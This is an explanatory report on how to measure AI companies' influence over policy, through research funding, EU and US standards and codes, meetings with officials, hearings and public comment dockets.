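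A second study, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), examined whether nonprofits supported their corporate donors when commenting on proposed US regulations. Agencies must usually publish proposed rules, accept public comments and respond to the main points. The study matched comments from 2003 to 2016 with grants from company foundations.

In a typical year, the chance that a company and a nonprofit both commented on the same rule was 0.175%. A grant from the company to the nonprofit in the same or previous year raised it by 0.133 percentage points, or 76%. This estimate compares each pair with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect drug companies giving to health charities that comment on the same rules anyway. Controlling for how active each company and nonprofit was that year reduced the increase to 46%. Grants made the year after the comments showed no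 link, which counts against the explanation that the two organisations were just becoming interested in the same subjects.

The nonprofits' comments also resembled the donors' more closely after a grant. Bertrand and colleagues compared the words in the two sets of comments, giving more weight to rare words. When they compared the same donor and nonprofit over time, similarity rose by 6.1% of a standard deviation, a small increase that is statistically significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that grants change the content of nonprofits' comments is therefore weaker than the evidence that they change when nonprofits comment.

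These results could arise because a company pays a nonprofit to change its position and comment, or because it finds a nonprofit that already agrees and pays for the staff time to say so. Bank of America's foundation, for instance, gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which promotes access to credit for poorer families. The next year both objected to a mortgage rule, arguing that large down payments would shut out borrowers. Greenlining had its own reasons for that view, and Bertrand and colleagues do not allege deception.

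Even the second explanation can mislead a regulator. An agency that hears the same argument from a bank and from a group representing poor borrowers may reasonably give it more weight if it doesn't know that the bank paid the group. The study found that agencies' explanations of their final rules were 16% of a standard deviation closer to a company's comment when a recent grantee had also commented. Agencies that usually name commenters also cited the company about 33% more often in those cases. Controlling for the company's lobbying of the agency made no difference. But this measures attention more than success, because an agency can discuss an argument at length and then reject it.

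Researchers could not yet repeat this study for OpenAI or Anthropic alone. The median company in the study commented on five rules in 14 years, so the method works only with hundreds of companies and thousands of rules. In a simpler version, researchers could list everyone who responds to a government consultation on AI and check which of them had recently received company money.

### How much AI research do companies fund?

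Abdalla and Abdalla checked the websites and CVs of computer science faculty at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for awards or grants from 14 large technology companies. They reported that 52% of the faculty with known funding had received such money at some point in their careers, and 58% of those who had also published on AI ethics. But many faculty members' funding was unknown, so the true shares could be much lower or higher. The last two columns below show the lowest and highest possible values.

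| Faculty | Funded | Not funded | Unknown | Share of known | If no unknowns were funded | If all unknowns were funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 | 72 | 118 | 52% | 29% | 73% |
| Working on AI | 48 | 35 | 52 | 58% | 36% | 74% |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 | 14 | 16 | 58% | 39% | 71% |

The ethics researchers had the same rate as AI researchers in general, so the figures don't suggest that companies singled out people who study the harms of AI. Still, a government looking for expert advice at these universities would have had trouble finding many people who had never taken the companies' money. When Abdalla and Abdalla also counted past jobs and funding during graduate study, 32 of the 33 ethics researchers with known histories had some financial tie. That count includes internships from long ago, and the four universities are among the richest in the field.

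More recent studies count papers instead of people. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) searched the funding statements of about 50,000 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that acknowledged industry funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year of data. These figures cover more than Big Tech, despite the paper's title, because the study counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry. Public and non-profit funders supported about 51% of papers between 2018 and 2022, roughly five times as many as industry.

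Industry authorship shows a similar rise and fall. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the share of papers with an industry author at five conferences peaked between 2018 and 2021 and had dropped notably by 2024, though it was still higher than in 2014. Companies may not have less influence on research as a result. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest they may be publishing through their own channels instead, and papers on a company's website do not appear in conference data.

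Funding statements miss many ties between researchers and companies. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in leading journals for ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. It found that 49% had ties recent enough to require disclosure under the journals' rules, but readers could identify a tie from the paper itself in only 20% of cases.

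Even the 49% is probably too low. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared public funding data with the CVs of the academics who edited these papers, and the public data showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. The 49% can't be scaled up in proportion, though. Just 10% of authors accounted for 79% of company support, so many of the missing grants probably went to people the study had already counted.

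### The critics and the recipients

Critics argue that companies can shape a field without telling anyone what to write. Researchers who need grants, data or computing power have a reason to choose questions that companies like. Birhane and colleagues quote the AI researcher Meredith Whittaker, who wrote that the companies "make the water in which AI research swims". Abdalla and Abdalla also argue that funding helps companies appear responsible. They cite the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon helped found in 2016. The human rights group Access Now later left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed its member companies' attitudes.

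Recipients can reply that they held their views before the money arrived. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that companies can support people who sincerely agree with them instead of paying anyone to change position. Other interviewees mentioned professorships, advisory boards and payments that free academics from teaching. Recipients who sincerely hold their views are not being dishonest, but funding them can still change the balance of views that officials hear. Suppose five think tanks favour licences for AI developers and five oppose them, and a company doubles the budgets of the five opponents. Officials will hear more from the opponents even though nobody has changed their mind.

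Peer review is less convincing as a safeguard against bias if the reviewers have the same industry ties as the authors. Academics who read early versions of Abdalla and Abdalla's paper had argued that it protects research. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that editors with recent industry ties handled 35% of the papers that had academic editors, and that about 30% of the reviewers who agreed to be named had such ties. The published papers disclosed none of these ties.

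The recipients' best argument is that independence can make research worse. Only the companies have full access to their models and data, so a researcher who refuses to work with them may be unable to study the most important systems. Abdalla and Abdalla accept this and suggest that laws could require companies to give unaffiliated academics access.

Companies sometimes treat funding as a source of bias. Google questioned the work of the Campaign for Accountability, a group critical of Google, because the group had received money from Oracle, a Google competitor. Yet Google said that policy influence did not drive its own academic partnerships "in any way". A former employee of its policy department disputed this and described using a professor to influence policy.

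### Conclusions, topics and silence

Changed conclusions are the clearest sign that funding had an effect, because researchers can compare what the same organisation said before and after a grant. *Hall of Mirrors* describes a US association of children's dentists that called soft drinks "a significant factor" in tooth decay, but described the evidence as "unclear" after receiving $1 million from the Coca-Cola Foundation. New evidence can also change a group's position, so the comparison is more convincing if similar groups without the grant kept theirs. Researchers could archive an AI think tank's statements on licensing, liability and open models each year and have people who don't know its funders score them.

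A change in what researchers study is harder to detect, since every paper may be accurate. Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the 295 papers they studied into five subjects by the sources the papers cited. Industry ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics. This pattern would be expected if companies preferred research on users' choices to research on their products, but also if they funded people who already studied users. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to track whether individual scientists changed subjects after their first company grant.

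Silence is the hardest to measure because it leaves no text to examine. The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, receives about a third of its money from industry. Abdalla and Abdalla observed that it had stayed largely quiet about ethical problems its funders caused, but acknowledged that the funding was not necessarily the reason. An institute may also stay quiet because it lacks the expertise, has other priorities or disagrees with the criticism.

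Researchers can look for silence by estimating how often a group would normally speak. Suppose a nonprofit responded to eight of ten government consultations on AI before receiving a company grant and four of ten afterwards, while similar groups without grants went from eight responses to seven on average. The nonprofit's responses fell by four and the others' by one, so the grant may account for three missing responses. With one nonprofit, the difference could easily be chance, but the same comparison across a hundred nonprofits would be informative.

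Even that test would miss some of the effect. A group that hopes for a grant next year may avoid criticising the company now, yet it would be counted as a group without company funding. If unfunded groups also hold back, they differ less from funded groups, and the measured effect is too small. Other critics may never find the money to start an organisation. Tobacco companies' reasons for funding research became public largely because lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. For AI companies, the equivalent evidence would be the grant proposals they rejected and the reasons they gave internally.

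## How much say do AI companies have over technical standards and voluntary codes?

AI companies' employees can help write the rules in standards bodies, where experts agree on technical standards that laws may later rely on. This gives companies a more direct role than funding a think tank, since officials still have to read the think tank's report and act on it. Voluntary codes can give companies an even larger role. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly drafted the main US code of 2026.

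### How a standard gains legal force

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or help run critical infrastructure. Many of the requirements are general. For instance, providers must reduce risks to an "acceptable" level, but the Act doesn't specify what level is acceptable. Legislators left such details to technical standards, which gain legal force in five steps:

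1. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies for a standard. It sent its request on AI to two of them, CEN and CENELEC, in 2023 and amended it in 2025 to match the final Act.
2. The two bodies' joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the text in working groups.
3. National standards bodies collect public comments on the draft and vote on it.
4. The Commission checks the standard against the Act and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.
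5. From then on, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements the standard covers.

A company can comply with the AI Act without following the standards, but it then has to show that its own method satisfies the Act, so most companies will probably follow them. Even after the European Commission publishes a reference to a standard, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission can then withdraw the reference. In February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it had not yet published a reference to any standard for the Act. Any influence companies had gained by then was over drafts with no legal effect.

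### Seats, comments and adopted text

| Measure | What it captures | Public data for JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Members by employer | Presence | One unofficial count |
| Chairs, convenors and editors | Control of meetings and drafts | Some names |
| Attendance | Active participation | None |
| Drafts and comments submitted | Attempts to change the text | None |
| Drafts and comments adopted | Success in changing the text | The final standard, but not who proposed each part |

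Counting committee seats measures only a company's presence, since a member may stay silent or argue for a change and lose. Counting the changes a committee adopts comes closer to measuring influence, but a simple adoption rate can mislead. Suppose company A submits 40 comments and the committee accepts 30, of which 28 only correct the wording. Company B submits five and the committee accepts one, which changes the definition of an acceptable risk. A's adoption rate is 75% and B's is 20%, yet B may have changed the standard more. Researchers would have to grade each change by its effect on what companies must do. They would also have to check whether anyone else proposed the same change, because the committee might then have made it without the company's comment.

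Counting comments also misses influence over the first draft. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for a long time, said that drafting often starts with an empty page and an open call for contributions. Companies that already have an internal policy can submit it and shape the standard from the start. If a company's policy becomes the first draft, it might submit few comments afterwards because it already has what it wanted.

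Outsiders cannot yet make these comparisons for JTC 21. Its agendas and minutes are not public, and its members' online platform shows which national body appointed each expert but not the expert's employer. The Commission argued that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of the private organisations CEN and CENELEC. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in the EU, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025. In the resulting decision, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman found no maladministration but encouraged the Commission to press standards bodies for more openness.

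### Who sits on JTC 21?

The most detailed count by employer is in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025). The group searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21, then added people described as involved in other members' posts or in conference profiles. It found 143 people. The last row below is that total minus the categories the group reported.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
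|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Other | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory's headline figure of 55% combines corporations and consultancies. The group acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it could not confirm everyone's membership. The Commission said the committee had more than 200 members. If it had exactly 200, the combined share could be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 57 members missing from the list worked for a corporation or consultancy, to 68%, if all of them did. The method may also overrepresent consultants, because they can win business by advertising their membership, while civil servants have less to gain. The group saw no reason to expect a bias in who advertises their membership.

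A newer survey seems to contradict this count. A JTC 21 task group surveyed members in March 2025, and the Commission reported that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Two months before the survey, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still the majority. The full results are on the members' platform, and the Commission's summary doesn't include a response rate.

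The two counts may differ mainly in how they classify consultants. If the 24 consultants count as independents, 62% of the people Corporate Europe Observatory found worked outside corporations, which agrees with the survey. Whether industry has a majority therefore depends on whom the consultants represent, which they do not have to declare publicly. Some of the group's sources suggested that large companies pay consultants to represent them in countries where the companies have no office.

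Frontier AI companies held few of the seats. Corporate Europe Observatory found four current Microsoft employees and at least one from Google, and it named nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. IBM and Huawei had four each. The larger companies may still have more influence than their seat counts would give them, because national delegations cast the votes and a multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three delegations. One anonymous expert described people from seven countries who expressed similar views and turned out to have the same line manager.

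Heads of delegation must present the position their national body agreed on, so leading a delegation doesn't give Microsoft that country's vote. But companies are well represented in the national bodies. Industry held more than half the seats on the UK's AI committee, while civil society had two of 89. An officer of another national committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five write the standards. If five people write a standard, one company employee makes up 20% of that group, even if the company has a much smaller share of the full membership.

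Companies do not hold all the key posts. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for some of the main standards the Commission requested, on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment.

### A standard the Commission turned down

European committees often start from international standards published by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). People who work at both levels told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies are even more dominant internationally. By June 2025, CEN and CENELEC had published 11 documents on AI, most of them adopted from ISO and IEC, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). A company that edits an international standard can therefore influence a European one before JTC 21 begins work.

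ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation, shows the limits of that advantage. A Microsoft employee edited it and also served as JTC 21's editor on the same subject. An expert on both committees described "a big push from the US, from Big Tech" to use it for the AI Act's quality management requirement. But 42001 covers how an organisation runs itself, while the Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act defines it as risk to people's health, safety and rights. The expert said the ISO definition would have let companies weigh human rights against profit.

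The Commission ruled 42001 unsuitable for the requirement. JTC 21 went through the text line by line, planning to keep what fitted the Act and change the rest. The companies that wanted the whole standard did not get it, even though a Microsoft employee was editor on both committees. They may still have influenced much of the wording. Once the European standard is final, researchers could compare it with 42001 clause by clause and check which surviving clauses companies had proposed.

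The dispute delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people involved suspected that large companies wanted the delay because it kept the work at the international level. Companies may also benefit if late standards delay the rules, and the EU has since postponed the Act's high-risk duties.

But a committee can be slow without anyone intending it. *Standard Setting Committees* (2012), by the economist Timothy Simcoe, examines the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The task force's work slowed between 1993 and 2003, and Simcoe linked the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from each standard as the internet became commercial. If a design choice could move sales from one company to another, each has a reason to hold out for its preferred version. A long delay at JTC 21 is therefore evidence that a lot is at stake,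 but not that any one company is obstructing the work.

### The case for company participation

The Commission argues that turning legal requirements into technical specifications takes industry expertise, and that companies will be the main users of the standards. Without company engineers, a committee might require a test that nobody can run. Corporate Europe Observatory proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission replied that such a rule would exclude every company that supplies AI systems.

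This argument is stronger for some decisions than for others. Engineers are well placed to say how to measure a hiring system's error rate for different groups of applicants, but not how large a difference between the groups the law should tolerate. JTC 21 has to answer both kinds of question, and the second is why critics object to leaving fundamental rights to a committee with so many company employees.

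Companies may also fill seats because few others can spare the time. Experts usually pay their own travel costs, and one nonprofit's representative said it took nine months just to get access to documents. ETUC, which represents workers, receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, not only AI. It can take part in discussions but cannot vote. Some groups are also short of volunteers. James Davenport of the University of Bath, who leads one of the working groups, asked in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)* for help with measures of bias and for more input on managing datasets. A low share of civil society members is therefore weak evidence that companies kept civil society out.

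### The EU's code of practice

JTC 21's standards are for high-risk systems. For general-purpose AI models, which concern frontier companies more directly, the EU relies on a code of practice. Developers can sign the code and use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, or show compliance in another way. The Commission could also give the code "general validity" across the EU. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 into how the Commission would decide whether to do so.

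Independent chairs and vice-chairs, many of them academics, led the drafting from autumn 2024 to July 2025. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but developers also had workshops with the chairs that other participants did not attend. *Coded for Privileged Access*, a report by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, alleged that this arrangement helped large technology companies weaken the code. It said the companies had "structural advantages from early on in the process", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

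The AI Act lets the Commission invite developers and national authorities to help draw up a code, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". This gave the Commission a legal basis for treating developers differently, but it does not answer the criticism that separate meetings gave developers more influence.

Birhane and colleagues write that the code was "diluted at each stage" until protections for human rights became optional. The third draft, in March 2025, fits their account because it moved large-scale discrimination from the list of risks every developer had to assess to a list of risks to consider. The drafts don't show why this changed. The chairs received comments from governments and researchers as well as companies, and may have changed their own minds. To attribute the change to developers, researchers would need the comments on each draft and notes from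 the workshops.

The list of signatories is also ambiguous evidence. By August 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, saying that the code went beyond the Act. A company may sign because it got the text it wanted or because proving compliance another way would cost more. The safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to write a safety framework, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published such frameworks before the drafting began. The chairs may have copied this practice because it was sensible, but the requirement still left these companies with less to change than a developer without a framework.

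### Who drafts the American standards?

The United States relies mainly on voluntary guidance for frontier models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023 after asking for comments on earlier drafts. It posted the comments online, so researchers can compare what a company asked for with the final text. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, previously called the US AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers.

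Other parts of the US government have been less open. Fortune (2026) reported that in August 2026 the White House reviewed a framework for evaluating AI models with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others but did not publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision "baffling". The meeting suggests that these companies had access, but outsiders cannot check whether they changed the framework.

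Companies also write standards without the government. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. The forum publishes recommended practices for testing models and managing their risks. Researchers could measure its influence by comparing how much of its text later appears in government guidance or law with how much comes from proposals by groups that developers do not fund. This would be a better measure than counting the forum's members by employer, since it exists to represent developers.

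The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is unusual because journalists found out who drafted it. President Trump announced the one-page agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on 29 September 2026. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had at a state dinner the week before. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, identified the other person as Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang gathered support for it. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Meta declined to comment to Politico.

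The Accord called for four layers of safety controls but set no penalties or deadlines. Trump said of the companies, "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the lunch where the others agreed to it. In December the six signatories and the administration added dates, which are listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026).

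| Date | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own model-safety team, engage an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for introducing technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls, and try to have a committee of independent directors check its compliance by then |

The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. The companies write the minimum standards that their own controls must meet. They also hire the auditors, who may hesitate to criticise a client that could replace them.

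Zuckerberg's part in the Accord is stronger evidence of influence than a seat on a committee, because the administration adopted a text that he reportedly drafted. The extent of that influence depends on what the administration would have done otherwise. In June it had used export controls to take two Anthropic models off the market, so it was willing to act without the companies' consent. A voluntary agreement was a large concession if the administration had been planning binding rules, but it may have increased oversight if none were planned. In early 2027, researchers could compare each company's minimum standards with the controls it already had. If they match, the company will have met that commitment without changing anything.

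## What do meetings, hearings and public comments show about access?

The European Commission and UK ministers publish lists of their meetings, legislatures publish the names of witnesses at their hearings, and US agencies publish most of the written comments they receive. A conversation at a state dinner, like the one that reportedly led to the White House Accord, leaves no official record. Officials choose whom to meet and legislators choose whom to invite, but anyone can send a comment, so industry has a much larger share of the meetings than of the comments.

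### Meetings with officials

An entry in a meeting log usually gives the date, the official, the outside organisation and a few words on the subject. One EU entry from January 2025 records a meeting between Meta and a commissioner's cabinet, or personal staff, on "the future of European competitiveness". Olivier Hoedeman had to file a formal request for documents to find out more. The logs also don't show why an official agreed to a meeting. The reason could be a planned data centre, a campaign donation or a question the official wanted answered.

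In 2025, companies accounted for 40% of meetings with members of European commissioners' cabinets, trade associations for 29% and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) for 16%, down from 22% in the Commission's previous term. The Good Lobby's *Who gets access to the EU Commission* takes these figures from the news service Table.Media. They cover every subject, and The Good Lobby links the fall in the NGOs' share to the Commission's shift from environmental policy to competitiveness, so they do not show that AI companies displaced NGOs. Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026) reported that US companies predominated, but Airbus had the most meetings of any company.

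The measured share of meetings also depends on which officials are counted. The Good Lobby's *How do corporate lobby groups shape the EU agenda* (2026) reports that Corporate Europe Observatory looked only at the 13 commissioners involved in simplifying EU rules and found that business accounted for 84% of their 2025 meetings and civil society for 7.8%. Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules* reports 146 declared meetings between technology companies and the Commission in the first half of 2025, with AI rules often on the agenda, but we can't calculate a share without a matching number for civil society. The closest figure for AI is still the 77% industry share in 2023 that one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees cited.

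In December 2024 the European Commission extended the duty to publish meetings to all its managers, according to *New data, more corporate access* (Kergueno, 2025). The number of recorded meetings could therefore jump in 2025 even if officials held no more meetings than before, so comparisons of EU totals over time have to allow for the change.

The meeting log of the UK's technology department (DSIT, 2026) has 62 entries for Kanishka Narayan, a minister responsible for AI, between 7 October and 1 December 2025. About 40 were with companies and investors, and five were with campaign or safety groups. Four of those five were about online safety, and the other, with the Center for AI Safety, was about the safety of AI itself. Frontier AI companies also had few meetings. OpenAI and Meta appear once each, and most of the other companies were chipmakers, data-centre firms, start-ups and venture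 capital funds.

Counting rows in this log can mislead. One of Narayan's five entries with campaign groups is a roundtable with 15 named participants, most of them charities and experts. By contrast, discussions about the Budget between the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and industry on 26 November take up ten rows, including two for the software company Sage. Counting organisations instead of rows would raise civil society's share. The two methods can give very different totals. At the UK's business department, 2,480 meetings from January 2023 to mid-2024 involved 7,392 individuals and organisations, according to Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field Appendices* (2025). Three entries in the technology department's log have no name, so a count for any one company may be too low.

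Short-term increases need the same care. Kendall's predecessor, Peter Kyle, held 15 meetings with seven AI and technology companies in the first quarter of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter, according to Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister “too cosy” with Google and Amazon* (2025). At least three of the 15, with Anthropic, Microsoft and Google, were part of a single series of talks on the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan. The talks took place on 6 and 7 January (DSIT, 2025), a week before the government published the plan. The log doesn't show whether the companies shaped the plan's final text or only heard what was in it.

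Some high meeting totals have little to do with AI. Google had more than 100 meetings with UK ministers in the two years to October 2025, according to a Guardian analysis quoted in *A lobbying imbalance* (Black, 2026), but it also has search, advertising and video businesses to discuss. OpenAI had six meetings with the technology department's ministers in the first half of 2025, according to an official answer in *OpenAI* (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

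The most serious gap in the UK record is advisers' meetings. Varun Chandra, a business adviser to the prime minister, held 16 undisclosed meetings with Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle, Apple and Meta in the year to October 2025. In one of them he offered to help an executive meet the prime minister, according to the Guardian report reposted by Hiru News as *Starmer adviser held 16 undisclosed meetings with top US tech bosses*. Departments publish data on special advisers, but its scope is narrow. The only meetings covered in the release from DESNZ, the energy department, are those with senior media figures.

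### Who testifies

Witness lists are short and complete, but researchers still have to decide whom each witness represents. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six hearings on AI oversight that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. The paper describes the participants as overwhelmingly from the technology industry and gives the industry's share as "ten of sixteen", but its appendix lists 21 witnesses. Leach labels eight of them (38%) as technology industry alone. Another five have a partial or past tie to the industry, and counting them raises the share to 62%.

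None of the 21 witnesses is labelled as current civil society. The closest is David Evan Harris, who is labelled an academic "formerly" in civil society, although the appendix lists adviser to the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy among his posts. Three witnesses (14%) came from frontier companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Brad Smith of Microsoft.

The broader count of 13 would be a poor measure of industry influence because it includes some of the industry's critics. William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee, testified at a hearing for insiders. Yoshua Bengio, whom Leach labels as both academia and industry, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

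Leach also examined what the witnesses and senators said, and argues that senators adopted three ideas from industry: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies must lead it. The order of the hearings supports part of this argument. At the first hearing, Altman said that OpenAI's tools might one day help cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems could not. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed both among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

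The evidence on inevitability is weaker. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker using the same image. But Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker cannot have taken it from Dally's testimony. Senators may have held some of these views before any company testified. To measure a change in those views, researchers would need the senators' earlier statements on AI, and ideally those of senators who did not attend.

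### Who comments

In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain, and later published 10,068 responses. *The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) excludes 485 of them as unserious, off-topic or too vague and sorts the rest.

| Group | Comments | Share | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Tech | 16 | 0.2% | 16 named companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft |
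| Small Tech | 249 | 2.6% | All other technology companies, and venture capital firms |
| "Civil Society" | 9,318 | 97.2% | Individuals, nonprofits, universities, governments, trade associations and companies outside technology |

The last group is much broader than civil society in the usual sense, since it includes JPMorgan Chase and the US Chamber of Commerce. The table therefore shows that technology companies sent few of the comments, but it doesn't show how many came from nonprofits. The published data also have narrower tags, such as "nonprofit" and "trade group", which would allow a fairer comparison.

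The mix of respondents also differs between countries, which *Lost in Translation* (2025) attributes partly to how governments sought comments. The paper reports that in an Australian consultation on AI, individuals sent 36% of the responses, firms 24% and nonprofits 14%.

Unlike US lobbying reports, public comments show what each company wanted. OpenAI, Google and Meta asked for federal rules that would override state AI laws. Anthropic asked for mandatory testing of models that might threaten national security, and for tighter export controls. Meta opposed export controls on open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Comments are therefore one of the best sources for the direction of a company's influence, though they don't show whether the final plan matched the requests.

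### Do companies overwhelm regulators with information?

The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for companies gaining control over regulation through the volume and complexity of the material they submit. AI seems a likely case because AI companies know the most about their own systems. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this theory by counting the sources that commenters cited.

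Tran and colleagues began with 208 search results in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, and kept 40 dockets, which are proposed rules or requests for information. All 40 were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped those shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, along with mass-campaign letters and unusable files. Businesses had sent 709 (27%) of the remaining 2,664 comments, more than any other group.

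A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then extracted the citations, with separate prompts for hyperlinks, footnotes and reference lists. Tran and colleagues compared its output with 101 documents they had marked by hand. About 80% of the citations it extracted were correct, and it found between 81% and 90% of the citations in the documents. The researchers sorted most citations by type using fixed rules and searches of research databases. For 2,714 that remained, Claude Opus 5 searched the web and proposed a category. The researchers kept the half of these proposals in which the model reported high confidence and coded the other citations themselves. Of the 623 kept classifications they checked, 620 were correct.

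Finally, they used a regression to compare commenters whose comments were the same length, allowing for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented repeatedly. The last column below shows each ratio multiplied by four, the model's estimate of the number of citations for a business comment of typical length.

| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length |
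|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 9.3 |
| Government | 2.15 | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 | 2.5 |

Compared with businesses, universities cited research articles about eight times as often, and civil society more than three times as often. Businesses relied mostly on websites. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture.

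This is good evidence against the simple idea that companies overwhelm regulators with citations, but it leaves several other possibilities open. Wagner's theory concerns volume, and a comparison at equal length removes any advantage a company gains by writing more. Citations are also only one kind of information. A company can describe its own test results or compliance costs without citing anything, and regulators may find that more useful than citations. Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, in which respondents said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations.

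The business category also covers far more than frontier AI companies. It leaves out trade associations, which cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did. Companies may leave legal arguments to their trade associations.

When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was preprints, papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 49% for civil society and 39% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations, and Tran and colleagues call the comparison exploratory. Universities cited their own research most often, at 40% of the research works they cited, compared with 16% for businesses. Tran and colleagues write that businesses do this most often, which is inconsistent with their data. Across all types of source, 38 organisations accounted for 55% of self-citations. Thirteen were civil society groups and ten were businesses, so heavy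 self-citation is concentrated in particular organisations more than in industry.

Preprints made up 42% of all the research cited, and their share did not differ reliably between groups once the model accounted for comment length and repeat commenters. Preprints are common in AI research and can be sound, but a regulator who relies on a company's preprint has less outside checking to draw on.

### What agencies do with comments

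Tran and colleagues measured what commenters supplied, not its effect on regulators. Many of the dockets have not led to a final rule that could be checked for such an effect. Tran and colleagues report that *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) and related studies on other subjects found that agencies respond to both the number and the content of comments, and that businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Earlier studies had found little evidence of such business influence. If businesses win more changes while citing fewer sources, citations are probably not what persuades agencies.

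An agency's acknowledgement of a comment is weak evidence that the comment had influence. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court. The same caution applies to the agency citations counted in *Hall of Mirrors*.

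Love's result is consistent with Yackee and Yackee's. Suppose an agency cites 90 comments and changes its rule in response to 30 of them. If 25 of those 30 came from businesses, business had a large advantage even though most of the cited comments led to no change.

### When a language model reads the comments

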